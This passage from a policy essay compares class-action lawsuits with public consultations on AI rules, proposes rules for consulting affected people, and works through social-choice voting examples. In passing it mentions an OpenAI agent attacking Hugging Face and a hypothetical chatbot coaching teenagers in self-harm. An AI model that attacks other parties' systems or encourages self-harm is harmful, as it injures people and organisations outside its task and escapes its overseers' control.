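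Cost is a fairly weak objection to conducting a survey. The Anthropic administrator expected to spend about $15 million on finding, notifying and paying the class. A survey at the $100,000 Google paid for its own would have added less than 1 percent to that cost.

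## What the cases imply for consulting people about AI

A company that asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should behave faces the same problem as a class lawyer, because a few people speak and the result affects many others. The table compares thirteen of the disputes. "Default" indicates whether someone who does nothing counts as a member.

| Dispute | Who spoke for the group | Default | Way out | Divisible relief? | How anyone measured wishes | Result |
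|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose Creek drug dogs | Three students | In | None | In practice, no | Not at all | Class certified |
| Illinois disability homes | Nine people with disabilities | In under the 2008 deal, out from 2011 | Written statement, from 2011 | Placements yes, size of institutions no | Over 2,500 written objections | First deal rejected, second approved |
| Google Books | Three authors | In | Form | Partly | Survey of 880 authors | Class set aside; Google won |
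| Anthropic's pirated books | Three writers | In | Form | Yes, by book | Claims, opt-outs, objections | Settlement approved |
| Facebook photo tagging | Three users | In | Form | Yes, by user | Claims, later an opt-in setting | Settlement approved |
| Clearview | Four replacement representatives | In | Form, but the face stays in the database | Money only | Opt-outs and objections | Approval set aside |
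| Workday hiring software | Five applicants | Out | Not joining | Money yes, changes to the software no | Over 15,000 people joined | Pending |
| AI slowdown (*Buist*) | Four subscribers | In, if certified | None from an injunction | Money yes, injunction no | Not at all | Pending |
| State suits against OpenAI | Attorneys general | In | None | Age checks yes, halt to new models no | Not at all | Pending |
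| Fortnite voice | Performers' union | In | None while in the unit | No | Votes on contracts, not on the charge | No public ruling |
| Hamburg office chatbot | Works council | In | None | Not if the court had banned it | Not at all | Order refused |
| France Télévisions | Works council | In | None | Partly | Count of about 800 users | One tool suspended, one left running |
| Meta's training in Germany | Consumer association | In | None | Yes, by user | Later survey of 1,000 users | Order refused |

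Nobody has reported that any of these representatives began by asking members which remedy they wanted. When someone did measure opinion, they usually did so later and on behalf of one side. Members' stated wishes clearly changed the result only in Illinois. Google Books survived because of fair use, and Facebook dropped photo tagging although many users had turned it on.

The disputes differ most in whether the people represented can opt out, and those with more to lose often have less opportunity to do so. An author in the Anthropic class stood to lose little besides a legal claim, yet she received a letter and an opt-out form. An Iowan or a French employee who might lose a product she uses every day received neither. A right to opt out would not have helped them, because the relief would have applied to everyone. Dissenting members therefore need some other protection when relief is indivisible.

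### Four answers to "whose preferences count?"

One answer is that only legal rights count. This view is most convincing when it protects a right that the majority would give up. If every other student in Goose Creek had liked the dogs, the three who sued would still have been entitled to a ruling. The view is hardest to defend in the case of the academic who had signed her copyright over to a publisher before Google scanned her out-of-print book. She wrote the book and wants people to find it, but on this view her opinion does not count.

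A representative can instead look to the interests that members share. This works well for Workday's applicants, most of whom cannot tell whether the software ranked them. They can hardly have an informed preference about it, but they all have an interest in fair treatment. The approach is harder to apply to Clearview, where the members' shared interest was money. The lawyers served that interest with a stake in the company's growth, which all eight original representatives rejected. Derrick Bell made a similar complaint about the school desegregation lawyers.

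Counting stated preferences, through votes or surveys, makes most sense when several lawful outcomes remain and the people affected understand them. Facebook's users, for example, were better placed than any judge to decide whether they wanted tag suggestions. Votes work less well when the harm falls on a small minority, as in the Fortnite dispute. The few actors who could imitate Darth Vader would be outvoted in any poll of 160,000 performers, most of whom would lose nothing if software took the work.

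Finally, the public interest might override all three. The strongest support for this is the attack on Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's agents, because ChatGPT users, however many are satisfied, could not accept that risk on another company's behalf. But the public interest can also help the stronger party. The Cologne judges cited the European Union's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI when they ruled for Meta, while people who appeared in other users' photographs had no form for objecting.

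None of the four considerations is enough alone, but they apply at different stages of a decision. Rights and harm to outsiders should rule some options out. The people affected should then choose among the remaining options, and a representative's view of their interests should replace their choice only when they cannot know enough to make it.

### Five rules and their counterexamples

Where a remedy can treat people differently, each person should decide for herself. Facebook's settlement allowed this, as does a union contract that lets a performer decide whether to license her voice. The rule fails when one person's choice costs someone else a job, as with the actors who imitate Darth Vader's voice. It also fails when people are free to refuse in name only, as staff representatives at the French publisher Infopro complained. So the choice must mostly affect the person making it, and she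 must be able to refuse without penalty.

When one decision must cover everyone, the decision-maker should hear dissenters separately and before deciding. The Illinois families were heard only after the lawyers had negotiated a settlement, which then collapsed. But if a product is dangerous, such as a chatbot that is coaching teenagers in self-harm, a judge should not wait for its supporters to organise. She can order a temporary safeguard and hear them before making it permanent. A hearing also adds little when the only question is whether a practice is legal, so the Goose Creek judges could do without one at that stage.

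Organisers of consultations about AI should never treat silence as consent. They still need a default for people who don't respond, just as Facebook had to either keep or delete a silent user's face template. They should choose the default that is easiest to reverse, as Facebook's settlement did and the rejected Google Books settlement did not.

Organisers who consult people about AI should report turnout along with the result. A large majority of voters approved the actors' 2026 contract, for example, but turnout was low. Turnout can also mislead when many eligible people have little at stake, and it couldn't be reliably calculated for Clearview's class because there was no reliable total of its members. Organisers should therefore also say how many people they invited, how they reached them, and how the most affected among them answered.

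Consultations about AI should include affected people outside the group. OpenAI's users could not speak for Hugging Face, and the subscribers in *Buist* do not speak for people who have no subscription. But outsiders can greatly outnumber the people with the most at stake. If all of Illinois had voted on the future of its institutions, the votes of about 6,000 residents would have barely affected the total. The organiser should therefore count insiders and outsiders separately and publish both figures.

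### Who has taken part in consultations on AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for Anthropic's AI chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike. The organisers kept rules that had support across the groups and trained a new model on them (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

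The new model was an experiment, and Anthropic had not promised to use the public's rules in its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic now describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude. It credits many people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, with contributing to the document.

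OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on these disagreements, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

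Two exercises in late 2025 used Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefing papers, questions experts and talks in small groups so that pollsters can record informed opinions. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on a forum about AI agents that the lab ran in November with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The other exercise, in October, concerned Colorado's law on software that makes predictions and decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organisers compared participants with control groups.

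California tried a more open approach in May 2026, when it opened its online consultation programme, Engaged California, to every resident with AI as the topic. The Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes an open phase, followed by discussions among a smaller group meant to reflect the state's workforce. A language model sorts and summarises the comments, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*.

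The largest consultation reached only customers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer talked with nearly 81,000 Claude users in 70 languages in December 2025.

| Exercise | Who took part | What organisers did with disagreement | Who decided what to do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative | Kept rules with support across opinion groups | Anthropic |
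| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people who could read English | Looked for shared preferences and left the rest for later | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| AI agents forum, 2025 | 503 people, representative samples of the US and India | Informed discussion, then a survey | The companies |
| Colorado law poll, 2025 | 202 people nationwide, 52 from Colorado | Discussion, with control groups | Lawmakers |
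| Engaged California, 2026 | Over 2,700 residents who signed up | Looked for areas of consensus | State officials |
| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Reported hopes and fears side by side | Anthropic |

None of these exercises was binding. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, but does not commit Meta to following the results. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says that the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions".

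### How the exercises measure up against the rules

Participants often asked for individual choice. In the agents forum, they were cautious about letting software handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if a person had to approve each action. They also wanted an agent to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language. Each user can have her own settings for both, so the companies could grant these requests without overriding anyone. The approval step does less for people who receive an email or an order from somebody else's agent.

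Dissenters fared worst in OpenAI's consultation. The company concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, although people are most likely to disagree with each other on the subjects where they disagreed with the Model Spec. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had misunderstood them. OpenAI acknowledged both problems. Deborah Rhode wanted class lawyers to tell the judge what disagreement they had found among class members. A company could easily do the equivalent by publishing each proposed change with the number of participants for and against it.

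Engaged California's *What we heard* reports about 2,700 participants, or roughly one resident in 14,500. Because they chose to join, the three most supported themes show what they wanted but little about what other residents wanted. According to a California Legislature analysis, AB 2103 would require the state to report participants' demographics each year and what happened to earlier recommendations. That follows the turnout rule fairly well, and reporting what happened to earlier recommendations may matter more than reporting demographics.

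The 81,000 interviews have the same weakness on a larger scale. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and people who avoid Claude could not take part. The interviews did reveal something a vote would have missed, which is that hope and alarm mostly appeared together in the same person. One lawyer used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read by himself. So Kevin Kelly, a contented author with a claim to a settlement payment, is not so unusual.

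Another user said that a company had laid her off to replace her with an AI system. The exercise did not include people who lost their jobs in the same way but do not use Claude. Polls of the general public include them, but only in the countries polled, and the Colorado poll had just 52 people from the state with the law. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points.

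Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, go much further and propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They argue that rivals would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this trust requires a witness they all believe. The Citizens' Track on AI similarly campaigns for citizens to deliberate within international AI governance. An assembly would hear from people outside the class in *Buist*, which covers only paying subscribers. But no one has yet given such a body any power, and a government that distrusts its members could ignore it.

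Question wording remains a problem even with good samples. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 percent of participants in the project's recurring Global Dialogues agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Only 28 percent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A company could quote the first figure to argue for more AI autonomy, and a regulator could quote the second to argue against it.

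### How the method of adding up decides the winner

Most of these organisers looked for agreement, which avoids the question of what to do when people want incompatible things. Social choice theory studies that question. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the voters are authors ranking possible outcomes of the Google Books suit: Google keeps the tool and pays them, Google asks permission first, or the snippets disappear.

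| Authors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep and pay | Remove | Ask first |
| 4 | Keep and pay | Ask first | Remove |
| 9 | Remove | Ask first | Keep and pay |
| 4 | Ask first | Keep and pay | Remove |
| 2 | Ask first | Remove | Keep and pay |

Three reasonable methods produce three winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. "Ask first" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "remove" and 20 for "keep and pay".
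- Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices, "ask first", and moves its six votes to those authors' second choices. "Keep and pay" then beats "remove" by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. "Keep and pay" beats "remove" 12 to 11, "remove" beats "ask first" 13 to 10, and "ask first" beats "keep and pay" 15 to 8. The results form a circle, so the method ignores the narrowest win, which leaves "remove" on top.

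A better survey of authors would therefore not have settled which order the court should make. The pollster would also have had to announce the counting method before anyone saw the answers, or each side would have picked the method that suited it.

People may also exaggerate once they know what is at stake. In another of the paper's examples, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5, but if she rates it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her own view. If the median is used instead, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by lying. If Google's pollsters had told authors about the lawsuit, the answers would have been more relevant, but authors would also have had a reason to overstate their grievances.

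Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree strongly might sometimes have separate AI systems, just as a divided group of friends can go to different restaurants. This amounts to a divisible remedy, and it too works only where people can be treated separately. A government may need one system for everybody, and a slowdown cannot cover some subscribers and not others.

Some of these counting choices are already built into chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot by having people compare pairs of answers, fitting a scoring model to their choices, and then training the chatbot to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on this step. With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible scoring model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, which favors answers that few people mind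 over answers that some people love and others hate. "Ask first" won the Borda count in the authors' example although only six of the 23 put it first.

The standard method also treats disagreement as error around one correct answer. A judge who finds that a class is divided has to decide whether the division matters, but the method has no such step. A broad enough group of raters would mark down a style roughly like GPT-4o's, which some users loved and others blamed for serious harm. Yet OpenAI released the model, so who the raters are and what they compare matter as much as how their ratings are combined.

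Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. These paid raters affect the product directly, which none of the 503 people in the agents forum could do. Nobody chose the raters to represent users, and a user who dislikes the result can opt out only by changing chatbots.

### Are courts a poor model for policy?

A critic could say that courts are a poor model for consultation. A court decides whether somebody broke an existing rule, usually in the past, while a consultation is about what the rules should be, often where nobody has a right yet. Legislators can trade one demand against another, spend money and change their minds next year, and judges can do little of this. In the Clearview case, for example, Judge Coleman left the balance between policing and privacy to legislatures. Courts are also right to ignore majority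 opinion in many cases, and an official who learned from them to count dissenters might end up polling people on whether to respect their neighbours' rights.

But the five rules concern who speaks for whom, and judges and pollsters both face that problem. An organiser learns as little from an unopened settlement notice as from an unanswered survey invitation. Litigation is also harder to separate from policy than the critic suggests. Facebook's settlement changed a default worldwide, and Iowa is asking one state's court to suspend tests of models that people would use everywhere.

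Consultations also lack some protections that courts provide. A class member can object to a settlement, and a judge who approves it must explain why. Two objectors persuaded an appeals court to overturn the Clearview settlement. None of OpenAI's participants could appeal the company's interpretation of their rankings.

But the critic is right about authority. A court can bind people who took no part in a case because it must follow legal procedures, and a legislature can bind people because voters can remove it. A poll has neither justification, so a company cannot treat a favourable result as permission from people outside the sample. Even if 90 percent of a well-drawn sample approved of Meta's training plan, everyone else in Europe would still have the right to object.
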